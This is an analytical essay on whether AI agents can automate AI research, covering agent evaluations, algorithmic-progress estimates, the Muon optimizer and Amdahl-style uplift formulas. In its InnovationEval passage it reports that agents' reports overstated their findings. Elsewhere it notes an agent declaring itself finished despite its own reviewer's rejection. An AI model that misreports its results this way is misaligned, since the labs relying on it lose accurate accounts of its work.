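2. They responded to criticism without creativity. AI reviewers found many of the flaws that the human experts later raised, but the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims.
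3. They didn't abandon approaches that were failing. The agent working on the alarm ruled out six approaches within 14 hours and then spent the rest of its time on a paper arguing that the internal signals didn't help.
4. They misjudged their resources. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent, and one declared itself finished hours before the deadline although its own reviewer had just rejected the paper.
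5. They lost track of instructions. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which alone would have disqualified them.

Better software around the model might have prevented some of this. A bug in OpenClaw forced 14 restarts in one run and five in the other, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context each time. To check, the team repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software. Sol clearly improved on the earlier work by finding a realistic dataset, but it still ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It also spent all of its $3,000 in just over two days, with almost 100 hours left.

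The reviewers may have been harsh because they knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the lead researchers are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. But the agents' own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance either. About half of the papers accepted at NeurIPS might fail a second review, which would matter for a borderline paper, but these papers' scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 were too low to be borderline.

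The study has no human control group, and a good researcher with six days and an unfamiliar question might not produce an acceptable paper either. The unspent budgets suggest that time wasn't the main obstacle for the agents, and Kirgis and colleagues expect that more time would have produced longer papers with the same faults.

For a forecast about frontier labs, the choice of questions matters more. Kirgis and colleagues concede that their findings might not apply to incremental questions, which need less creativity, and that nobody knows how much frontier development depends on open-ended research. Their result therefore doesn't refute the labs' claim about incremental work, but it is evidence against the further idea that a researcher can hand over an entire project and just judge what comes back.

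### Inventing a training method

A project can leave the method open and still have a measurable result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, an Epoch AI test in which agents try to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper they have never seen. The first technique they tried to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which trains a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes.

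GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, although their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The agents' reports also overstated their findings, so a lab relying on them would have had to repeat the work to learn how little the agents had achieved.

Fable 5's weak result on InnovationEval is striking because the model closed 81.7% of the gap to the human record in Prime Intellect's optimizer runs. It could draw on published methods in those runs, while InnovationEval required something it didn't already know. Part of the weakness may be deliberate, since Kirgis and colleagues write that Anthropic limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. Those limits evidently didn't stop it from doing well in the optimizer runs, though.

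SDPO is also a demanding standard. It worked well enough for its inventors to publish it, whereas many research projects produce no useful method. An agent that reached 15% of SDPO's gain may have done no worse than a typical researcher with the same budget. Two newer models did better in the test, but they had already been exposed to SDPO, so their results don't show whether agents are becoming more inventive.

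### Designing evaluations and planning projects

METR tested judgement more directly in November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues updated its measurements of AI capabilities. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

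Designing evaluations is part of ordinary lab work, and METR's staff do it for a living, so their verdict should be taken seriously. But a result of zero is hard to interpret without a human comparison, because experienced researchers might also reject most of their colleagues' first proposals. The philosophy task includes a human comparison, but it is less relevant to what a lab needs.

Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more creative tasks and said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on them. He is one of the lead researchers on the shadow evaluations, so his comment adds little independent support.

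Epoch AI has tried to automate its own staff's jobs. Its tasks include graphic design and planning research projects, and it holds models to the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned on average 65% of the points on a grading scheme. This doesn't mean they finished 65% of the tasks. A research plan might earn points for its budget, timetable and summary of earlier work and still be useless because it addresses the wrong question.

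A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI had tested six models, including the two newer ones in the title, and that none met its standard for employees. Epoch AI is a research group that doesn't train frontier models, so its jobs are only a rough guide to those at a lab. But its test covers the strongest public models of late 2026, while the agents in the shadow evaluations and InnovationEval ran on models their developers have since replaced.

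### Agents that outperformed two researchers

The best evidence that agents can do open-ended research comes from Anthropic's project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This matters for AI safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Several agents worked on the project in parallel and shared their findings.

Anthropic measured success as the share of a performance gap that the agents closed. The gap ran from the weak supervisor's own performance to the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers.

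Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, and the agents recovered 97%. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, for example, the researchers would have reached 64.6% and the agents 79.4%. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 per agent-hour. If the researchers worked 40 hours each, the agents had about ten times their combined working time. That might not matter to a lab, since enough agents working at once can complete 800 agent-hours in a few days.

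Anthropic calls this an open-ended research project, while Kirgis and colleagues group it with tasks that a computer can verify. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the agents designed every experiment but people chose the problem and the measure of success beforehand.

A fixed measure spares agents several of the decisions that the agents in the shadow evaluations got wrong. An agent that scores 40% on this scale can use its score to tell that it isn't finished and that an idea that raises the score to 45% is worth keeping. By contrast, the agent designing an alarm had to decide for itself which datasets would be a fair test and when a negative result was convincing.

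The measure also had a drawback. The agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic deploys. Agents that optimize a score may find methods that depend on the particular models and data used to compute it, so someone still has to notice that a nearly perfect score on a small test isn't the discovery the lab wanted. The human researchers' method might not have transferred either, so poor transfer doesn't change the fact that the agents did better on the test, but it makes the 97% a poor estimate of the agents' value to the lab.

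### A missing check, or a delay

One reading is that agents need to be given a score, and that it matters little whether the code is old or new. The second claim is well supported. In the shadow evaluations, agents wrote the code for new experiments without help, and in an earlier experiment by Kapoor and others, an agent built and released an iPhone app by itself. Working on an existing system didn't guarantee success, as OpenAI's unsolved research bugs show.

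Claude fixed the crashing jobs without a score because it could test each guess quickly. Agents seem to benefit from any fast, trustworthy way to tell whether they have succeeded, and a numerical score is only one example. But a score is not always enough. InnovationEval had a measurable goal, and agents still achieved little when they had to find a method that was new to them. The weak-to-strong project shows that they can sometimes find one, at least on a problem where two people had made only modest progress in a week.

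A second reading is that models' judgement is improving as their coding has, but months or years behind it. This builds on Anthropic's suggestion that models may eventually learn research taste. The rising success rate in open-ended sessions and the improvement on the next-step test both fit this reading. So does one result from the shadow evaluations, where Opus 4.8 did much better at both literature review and writing when it used extended reasoning.

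These trends come mostly from tasks in which a person has already chosen the problem. Evidence on larger decisions consists of single measurements, which can't show a trend. Repeating a test with newer models is difficult because the answer may be in their training data, as happened with SDPO. Kirgis and colleagues plan further shadow evaluations with Opus 5, Fable 5 and other models on a larger set of papers. If the newer models restart failing projects and design convincing experiments, the delay explanation will look much stronger.

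The two curves may also have different shapes. Newsroom America attributes much of the progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers and so works best where a computer can check them. A computer can't check a choice of research direction in this way, or can do so only months later.

AI reviewers could provide a substitute, and a developer could in principle train agents to satisfy them. In the shadow evaluations, AI reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers and found many of the same faults as the experts. But both papers were bad, so the results can't show whether the reviewers recognize good research or reject nearly everything. The reviewers were also too generous, mostly returning a "weak reject" where the experts saw no case for acceptance, and they listed fatal flaws alongside trivial ones.

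METR's evaluation-design task is important because an agent that could write trustworthy tests for its own work could turn many open-ended problems into the kind agents already excel at. As long as people have to write those tests, a lab can delegate only the research that its staff can find reliable ways to check.

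## Whether small improvements account for most progress

If most AI progress comes from a few large ideas, agents could take over all the incremental work at a lab and still speed up progress only modestly. The evidence on where progress comes from seems contradictory. Small changes account for most of the gain in the nanoGPT speedrun, but a single architecture change accounts for most of the gain researchers have traced in language models between 2012 and 2023.

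### The speedrun's 77 records

Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records on the speedrun's main track, which together made training 31 times as fast. In April 2026, METR used Claude Code to help sort the records by depth (how non-obvious the idea was) and origin (where it came from).

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Depth: shallow | Using a library or adjusting a setting | Upgrading to a newer version of PyTorch, a standard programming library |
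| Depth: moderate | An adaptation that takes expertise | Increasing the batch size (the amount of text per training step) in three phases |
| Depth: deep | A novel idea, or a surprising use of one from another field | Giving the model extra information about pairs of neighbouring tokens |
| Depth: breakthrough | New research that others adopt widely | The Muon optimizer |
| Origin: imported | A technique taken directly from a paper or library | The FlashAttention 3 library |
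| Origin: adapted | Existing work with significant changes | Shortcut connections borrowed from U-net, an older network design |
| Origin: invented | An idea that began in the speedrun | Muon, or a new attention mechanism in record 58 |

Shallow and moderate changes together supplied roughly 21x of the 31x speedup. That looks like two thirds, but speedups multiply, so the real share is larger. The contest's founder, Keller Jordan (2024), in *Modded-NanoGPT*, lists the early record times. The second record cut training from 45 minutes to 31.4, and the twelfth cut it from 7.2 minutes to 5.03. Both made the program 1.43 times as fast, although one saved 13.6 minutes and the other 2.2. Logarithms give them equal credit:

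share of the gain = ln(speedup from these changes) / ln(total speedup)

If the shallow and moderate changes multiply to 21x, the other changes supplied 31/21, or about 1.5x, and the shallow and moderate changes account for ln 21 / ln 31, or 89%, of the gain on a logarithmic scale. METR's figures by origin suggest that multiplying is correct. Imported ideas supplied 6.7x, adapted ideas 3.0x and invented ideas 1.6x. These figures multiply to 32, which matches the 31x total apart from rounding, but add up to only 11.3. On the logarithmic scale, imported ideas supplied a little over half of the gain and invented ideas about a seventh.

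The 89% figure depends on how METR classified the records. The record that introduced Muon made training 1.26 times as fast. Two later records improved Muon and spread its calculations across the chips, bringing the combined speedup of the three to 1.63x. Since all the deep and breakthrough records together gave only about 1.5x, METR must have classified at least one of the follow-ups as shallow or moderate. That classification is defensible, but it counts gains as incremental even though nobody could have made them without Muon.

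Some shallow records also relied on difficult work that other people had done. The twelfth record came from switching to FlexAttention, a newly released tool for computing which tokens draw on which others. The tool is sophisticated, but the contestant essentially just adopted it. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but a third of the later records were inventions. A frontier lab's situation is probably closer to that of the later records, since the lab has already adopted most of what others have published.

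The later improvements were also small. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes from 2025, with a rough estimate of the time each one saved. None saved more than four seconds. Together they saved about 28 seconds, though half of that came from the four largest.

### The move to the Transformer

Anson Ho and others estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace that gain to particular inventions. They measured each invention by its compute-equivalent gain. If the old method needs compute C to reach a certain loss and the new method needs C/f, the gain is f.

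The researchers began with ablations, in which they took a small modern Transformer, replaced one component at a time, such as the optimizer, with an older version, and measured how much more computing the model then needed. With most replacements, it needed less than twice as much. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern model should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network that most language models used before 2017, but the measured figure was 7.9. Combining the gains from separately tested improvements can therefore exaggerate their total effect. The speedrun avoids this problem because each record builds on the last one.

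To explain the gap between 7.9x and 22,000x, Gundlach and colleagues tested whether some gains grow with scale. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes, none with more than 29 million parameters. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching a fairly easy loss target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. As computing increased, Transformers with the main refinements since 2017 improved at nearly the same rate as those without them, so the refinements saved about the same proportion of computing at every size.

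A single invention can look like a series of inventions if its advantage grows with scale. Suppose a new architecture is 10 times as efficient as the old one in small models, and this advantage doubles with every hundredfold increase in computing. After three such increases, it is 80 times as efficient. Someone who compares each new model with the old architecture will measure an eightfold improvement over that period, even though there were no further inventions.

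The measured rate of progress therefore depends heavily on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models. The models' efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2x when measured against ordinary Transformers.

At the computing levels of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a gain of 352x to the Transformer and 3.7x to Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to how labs divide computing between a larger model and more training text. Everything else they include comes to 2.6x, and multiplying the three gives a total gain of about 3,360x. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer accounts for 72% of this, Chinchilla scaling for 16% and the rest for 12%.

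### How far to trust the 72%

The 352x figure is an extrapolation. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho points out that Gundlach and colleagues apply the experimental results at a scale about five orders of magnitude larger than the experiments reached. He still accepts the main criticism of his earlier estimate, that much of the progress he had attributed to a steady supply of new algorithms may have come from enlarging models that used a few old ones.

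The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings for the LSTMs might narrow the gap. When they varied the difference between the two scaling trends by 25% in either direction, the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling still accounted for most of the gain.

Their total also falls short of 22,000x by a factor of 6.5. Many small improvements could fill that gap, but even if they filled all of it, the two large changes would still account for about 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale (ln 1,309 / ln 22,000). The gap may not exist, since the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that the 22,000x figure could be about ten times too high.

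Gundlach later estimated the rate of progress from the speedrun's records, instead of running his own experiments, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026). He treated the contest as a rerun of progress since GPT-2, because the starting program resembles that 2019 model, and spread the speedup over seven years. This gives about 1.6x a year, close to what the earlier experiments imply for small models. He found no speedrun change whose benefit clearly grows with scale, and the gains were slightly larger in smaller models.

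The two results are compatible because a contest with a fixed model size can't show the kind of gain that made the Transformer so valuable. But the speedrun also suggests that the experiments missed some small improvements. For 2019 to 2023, it implies a gain of 6.8x, while the experiments predict 2.85x. Gundlach suspects that some speedrun tricks don't work in larger models and that contestants tuned others too closely to the target, but he also thinks his list of innovations is probably incomplete.

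### Byrnes's argument and the replies

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes takes the case against small improvements further in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026). He estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the right settings for it, changes to the core learning algorithm have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He puts better data, methods for handling long texts, and new kinds of training such as reinforcement learning in separate categories.

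He also sets apart hardware-specific optimizations, which take a lot of engineering but have a ceiling, because a chip can't do useful work more than 100% of the time. Suppose a lab uses 60% of its chips' capacity, buys more chips, and falls to 40% because the larger cluster spends more time moving data around. If engineers then bring it back to 60%, they have made the new cluster 1.5 times as productive, but the lab's software is no more efficient than before the purchase. This work is incremental and necessary, and it would show up as a speedup on a starter-code test, but counting it as algorithmic progress on top of the extra chips counts the same gain twice.

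Byrnes suspects that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did something similar when he guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress had reached about 4x a year. Amodei wrote that every frontier company regularly finds improvements, frequently small ones of about 1.2x, sometimes medium ones of about 2x, and once in a while very large ones of about 10x. About 13 small improvements match one very large one (ln 10 / ln 1.2), and a lab that found one small improvement a month would gain almost 9x in a year. Frequent small improvements could therefore account for most progress, but Amodei doesn't give the frequencies needed to tell whether they do.

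Byrnes readily admits that he has never trained a language model, and Amodei can see results that no outsider can. Replies to the essay exposed gaps in the public evidence. One commenter listed more than a dozen techniques from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot that the 2025 experiments hadn't tested, and put the gain from Muon alone at about 2x. One of the experimenters replied that they had set out to explain progress only up to 2023. Another commenter argued that reinforcement learning should count as an efficiency gain, because a small model trained with it can match a much larger one trained without it. The evidence constrains the estimate so loosely that Byrnes raised his from 3–5x to 10x after the first round of comments.

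### Progress through data

Architecture experiments on a fixed set of texts don't measure gains from better training data, and data work may be the strongest case for incremental progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of public recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, then compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Training became 12 times as efficient with the newer data and 3.7 times as efficient with the newer model recipes.

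Multiplying those figures gives 44x, which again overstates the combined gain. Patel and Han estimate 1.57x a year for both changes together, which compounds to about 15x over six years.

Most of the newer datasets came from the same public web crawl, and their makers had mainly improved how they extracted, filtered and selected the text. A lab can test a new filter by training a small model on the filtered text, as in a starter-code task. Patel and Han report AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that automated researchers could make this kind of progress by experiment. Their study doesn't cover data that experts write to order or that other AI models generate.

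Part of the gain from data may also come from training data that better matches the benchmarks. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), an essay by Beren Millidge, contrasts Llama 2, an older model trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, with Qwen3, trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge expects Llama 2 to know more about obscure internet forums, but nobody tests for that. If developers choose data to resemble the tests, a 12x gain on those tests can be real without being a 12x gain in everything a user might want.

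Nathan Lambert gives a similar account of frontier labs in *State of play of AI progress* (Interconnects, 2025). He says labs commonly pay thousands to millions of dollars for new training data that looks practically identical to a popular benchmark, then improve on that benchmark step by step. In post-training, they train many intermediate versions of a model and sometimes merge them, adding new abilities a little at a time.

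Lambert doesn't conclude that agents could do all of this. When he and his colleagues built the open model Tülu 3, a small synthetic dataset for following instructions unexpectedly improved mathematics and reasoning. He calls this "a lucky find" rather than a gain that anyone could have reached through incremental improvement. He also says that raising scores and lowering losses is crucial for making a model a bit better, but doesn't lead anyone to train GPT-3 or to scale up reinforcement learning into a reasoning model such as OpenAI's o1.

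Gundlach and colleagues describe a history of long periods of refinement and rare changes of architecture, and they go further by suggesting that future progress may depend on fundamentally new architectures. Their evidence is thin because it rests largely on one transition. Research on other algorithms offers some support for expecting incremental progress instead. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, cite a 2013 survey by Katja Grace of fields such as chess programs and physics simulations, in which improvements tended to be incremental and formed a fairly smooth curve. But a smooth curve is weaker evidence of incremental progress in AI, because a single invention can produce one when computing grows steadily.

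### Choosing what will work at scale

According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5's pre-training, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. Some ideas do the reverse. Suppose one change makes training 1.3 times as efficient at every size. Another makes it only 1.1 times as efficient in a small model, but this multiplier grows by a factor of 1.2 with every tenfold increase in computing. An agent that ranks changes by a small test will pick the first, even though the second would make training about 2.3 times as efficient (1.1 × 1.2^4) with 10,000 times as much computing.

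An agent could test both changes at several sizes, which would show the trend. But these tests take more compute, and noise can hide a difference between 1.1x and 1.3x. Part of a researcher's skill is deciding which unimpressive results are worth a larger test.

More computing may reduce the need for that skill. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* supposes that nobody had discovered the Transformer, and argues that at the scale of 2026 even a badly built one would beat an LSTM so clearly that researchers could hardly miss it.

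Small tests can also miss the value of a change that mainly makes large runs possible. For example, a method that keeps training stable in a very large network may do nothing for a small one that was already stable. Patel and Han think making large runs possible was the chief value of much work on model design since 2019.

### Muon as a test case

Muon is the speedrun's best-known success outside the contest. For each large table of parameters, an optimizer computes a table of corrections. Such a table is a combination of separate directions of change, each with its own strength, and usually a few strong directions dominate. Muon brings the strengths close to one another, so that weak directions also contribute. Calculating this exactly would be too slow, so Muon applies a short formula five times to each strength s:

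new s = 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

Strengths of 0.5 and 0.1 become about 0.77 and 0.71, so a fivefold difference nearly disappears. In practice, Muon applies the formula to the whole table at once using matrix multiplications, which AI chips do fastest.

Muon's history partly supports both sides of the argument. The approach came from a theoretical paper by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse. Jordan and his collaborators settled many of the details, including the formula's coefficients, by trial and error in an image-recognition speedrun. They chose the coefficients for speed over precision. METR's "breakthrough" label is fair, but dozens of small experiments went into Muon.

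Jordan concedes that some speedrun techniques are unlikely to scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network. To test the rest, he applied the October 2024 program to a 1.5-billion-parameter model. It matched GPT-2 on a common-sense reasoning benchmark for $233, while Karpathy's earlier version cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. By then, the small model was training about 3.5 times as fast as its own baseline. Cost and speed are different measures, but the comparison suggests that much, but not all, of the gain carried over to the larger model.

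Developers have since used Muon on much larger models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that its developers used Muon for most of the model because it made learning faster and more stable. They kept AdamW, the usual optimizer, for several components, including the one that turns tokens into numbers, and rescaled Muon's corrections so they could reuse their AdamW settings. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon matched or beat AdamW in tests on models with up to 72 billion parameters, and did even better with larger batches.

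The size of the advantage is much less certain. *Muon* (2025) reports that the optimizer needs about half as much compute as AdamW at every model size tested. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), the standard version of Muon saved only about 10% at 1.2 billion parameters, and a modified version saved 20–30%. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares the two optimizers on small models. Muon won every comparison with equal data, but AdamW took less time on language because Muon's own calculations took up more than half of the training time.

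A later stage of training can even reverse the result. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* that AdamW outperforms Muon after fine-tuning if the model was pre-trained on enough text. Larger models need less text per parameter for this to happen. A lab that chose its optimizer by pre-training loss alone, as the speedrun does, could pick the wrong one for the model it releases.

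### What "most progress" can mean

Most improvements are clearly incremental if each one counts equally. Whether they account for most of the logarithmic gain depends on the scale and the starting date. The table below divides the 3,360x gain that Gundlach and colleagues calculated for 2023 into rounded shares. They took the 2x for mixture-of-experts models from earlier literature, which leaves 1.3x for the other refinements.

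| Change | Gain | Share of gain since LSTMs | Share of gain since the Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 352x | 72% | – |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7x | 16% | 58% |
| Mixture-of-experts models | 2x | 9% | 31% |
| Other refinements | 1.3x | 3% | 12% |

Favaro and Clark gave the Transformer and mixture-of-experts models as their examples of rare, large ideas. If everything else in the table counts as incremental, incremental changes accounted for about 19% of the gain since LSTMs but 69% of the gain since the Transformer. Most of that 69% came from Chinchilla scaling, which is incremental because it changed only the balance between model size and training data. But finding it meant doubting a rule the field had followed since 2020 and paying for many large training runs to check it.

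Even the 69% depends heavily on which estimates are used. Forethought cites research estimating a 7x gain from mixture-of-experts models for a training run of roughly this size, which would lower the incremental share since the Transformer to about 45%. Including Patel and Han's gains from data would raise it again. Reasoning models, which Epoch AI has estimated are equivalent to roughly a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, would lower it if they count as a new idea. These estimates come from different scales and benchmarks, so they can't simply be combined.

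Favaro and Clark's claim is easiest to defend for the years between large ideas, but restricting it to those years makes it nearly true by definition, because the large ideas are left out. The claim gives some reason to expect that agents could speed up progress in those years, but much less reason to expect that they would bring the next large idea sooner. If a lab in 2016 had used agents that could only refine LSTMs, they would have needed about 32 successive improvements of 1.2x to match the gain that the Transformer alone had produced by 2023.

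## From the share of work automated to the speed of research

Even if incremental work drives most progress and agents can do all of it, the speedup still depends on how much other work remains for people and whether the lab has enough chips to test what the agents produce.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, gives the effect of speeding up one part of a process. If a share p of the work goes k times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, then

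speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Suppose a project takes 100 working days, 80 of them on incremental work. If agents do the incremental work ten times as fast, it takes 8 days and the whole project takes 28, a speedup of about 3.6x. Even if agents did the incremental work instantly, the other 20 days of work would remain, so the speedup can't exceed 5x.

| Share of work automated (p) | Agents 10 times as fast | Agents 100 times as fast | Agents infinitely fast |
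|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 80% | 3.6x | 4.8x | 5x |
| 95% | 6.9x | 16.8x | 20x |

The share of work left unautomated usually matters more than the speed of the agents. If agents do 80% of the work at ten times the original speed, research speeds up 3.6x overall. Making those agents another ten times faster raises this to 4.8x, while extending the original agents to 90% of the work raises it to 5.3x. Agent speed matters more when very little work is left over. If agents do 95% of 100 days' work at tenfold speed, their part still takes 9.5 days, while the rest takes only 5.

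"Most work is incremental" could mean 51% or 95%, so automating the incremental work could speed up research by at most 2x or at most 20x. Anthropic describes a possible future in which setting direction is a single-digit percentage of the work and Claude handles the rest. Setting direction would then cap the speedup at 11x if it were 9% of the work and at 100x if it were 1%. Surveys of lab work are least informative about this share, and Owen couldn't estimate how much time planning takes.

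The value of k is uncertain too. In February, METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An AI judge estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. If p is 80%, these values of k give overall speedups of 1.4x and 3.8x. The time savings estimates cover only tasks that people chose to do with an agent, which are probably the ones where it helps most.

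Automation also creates work. If people spend 8 days checking what the agents did in the example above, the project takes 36 days and the speedup falls from 3.6x to 2.8x. Anthropic has automated some of this checking. It estimated that its automated reviewer could have stopped about a third of the bugs that caused past incidents on claude.ai. That is impressive because good engineers had missed those bugs, but the reviewer would still have missed about two thirds of them, which is a reason to keep people involved.

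### When the mix of work can change

Amdahl's law applies to a fixed list of tasks, but a researcher can change the list. If code takes little time to write, she can write five versions of an experiment instead of spending a day deciding which one to write. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. In a July post giving his own views, METR researcher Kwa (2026) compares inputs with a low σ to left and right shoes, since more of one is useless without the other. Inputs with a high σ are more like butter and margarine, which can replace each other.

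Suppose a researcher spent a share β of her time coding before AI. She now codes g times as fast and gets no help with anything else. If she divides her time sensibly, her total output rises by

uplift = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

With σ = 0, this is Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, it becomes g^β, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case. For a researcher who spent half her time coding and now codes ten times as fast, the uplift is 1.8x if σ is 0, 2.3x if it is 0.5, 3.2x if it is 1 and 5.5x if it is 2.

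There is still a ceiling whenever σ is below 1, because people must do the remaining tasks and cheap code can only partly make up for them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives it for a lab in which AI can do a share α of research tasks:

ceiling = (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.61, the value in Tadepalli's calibration, the ceilings for 50%, 80% and 95% automation are about 6x, 62x and 2,200x, compared with 2x, 5x and 20x under Amdahl's law. A lab would need almost unlimited AI labour to approach them, though. At 80% automation and tenfold speed, the same σ gives 5.2x, not far above Amdahl's 3.6x. Flexibility therefore matters a great deal for forecasts about extremely fast and plentiful agents, but much less for the near future.

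### Anthropic's figures

Several attempts to put numbers into these formulas start from data about Anthropic. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, engineers merged on average eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity rather than quality.

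The two figures are only roughly consistent. If 20% of an eightfold output didn't come from Claude, each engineer was producing 1.6 times as much non-Claude code as an engineer's total output in 2024. Anthropic explains that its attribution has gaps and that the remaining 20% includes automatically generated files. Its leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more when they also count scripts and experimental code.

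Neither figure by itself is much evidence about productivity. The AI safety organization Redwood Research discusses a third figure in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (April 2026). It comes from a March poll of 130 employees across Anthropic's research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true uplift was somewhat lower, partly because METR has shown that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

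Redwood Research objects that the 4x could mean several things. If AI is as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking, the company is close to a dramatic acceleration. If last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, the benefit is smaller, because people take on tasks of little value once AI makes them quick. Redwood guesses, with low confidence, that the figure is 1.55x in the first sense. It adds that Anthropic employees who have thought carefully about the question probably put it closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

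In an earlier exchange, Redwood Research argued that even if AI wrote 90% of a company's code, its engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because much of the extra code would have little value. A reader replied that engineers are still responsible for the quality of the code they merge. That should limit faulty code, but code that works can still have little value.

Respondents to METR's survey of technical workers, which included people outside Anthropic, gave lower estimates than respondents to Anthropic's poll. They estimated the increase in the value of their work at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x a year later. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew how wrong such estimates had been before.

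### Inferring uplift from eight times as much code

Kwa tries to avoid self-reports by working backwards from the merged code. He assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that a line of code is worth as much as before, and that AI helps only with coding. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the uplift is then 8^0.5, or 2.83x. More surprisingly, the uplift hardly changes for other values of σ.

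Let M be the increase in code, U the uplift and s the share of time that researchers now spend coding. The derivation has three steps:

1. Code output is coding speed multiplied by coding hours, so M = g × s/β.
2. Researchers who divide their time to get the most research done will choose s = β × g^(σ−1) / [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)].
3. The expression in square brackets equals U^(σ−1), by the earlier formula for uplift. Substituting gives M = g^σ / U^(σ−1).

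With M = 8, β = 0.5 and a chosen σ, these equations determine both g and U. For σ = 2, for example, U = (g + 1)/2 and g²/U = 8. Combining them gives g² = 4g + 4, so g is 4.83 and U is 2.91. Kwa's results for a range of values are:

| σ | Coding speed per hour (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8.0x | 50% | 2.83x |
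| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

If code and other work are poor substitutes, researchers move their time away from coding, so they must be coding extremely fast to produce eight times as much code. They benefit from the time this frees for other work. If the two are good substitutes, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller gain in coding speed produces the same amount of code. The overall gain in research speed is nearly the same in both cases.

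They cancel so well because of a coincidence. For σ near 1, the logarithm of the uplift changes by approximately

β(1 − β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

The square bracket is zero when ln M = 2, or M = e² ≈ 7.39. Anthropic's 8 happens to be close to that, so the bracket is only 0.08. If engineers had merged 30 times as much code, the bracket would be 2.4, and the estimate would depend heavily on σ.

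Kwa's estimate is robust to the parameter that economists argue about. It depends far more on β, the share of researchers' time that went to coding before AI. Nobody has measured this share well, and Kwa set it at the rough median of what people he asked found reasonable. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the uplift is 1.9x if the share was 30% and 4.3x if it was 70%. The uplift exceeds 2x only if the share was more than a third.

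### Strict bottlenecks and code of little value

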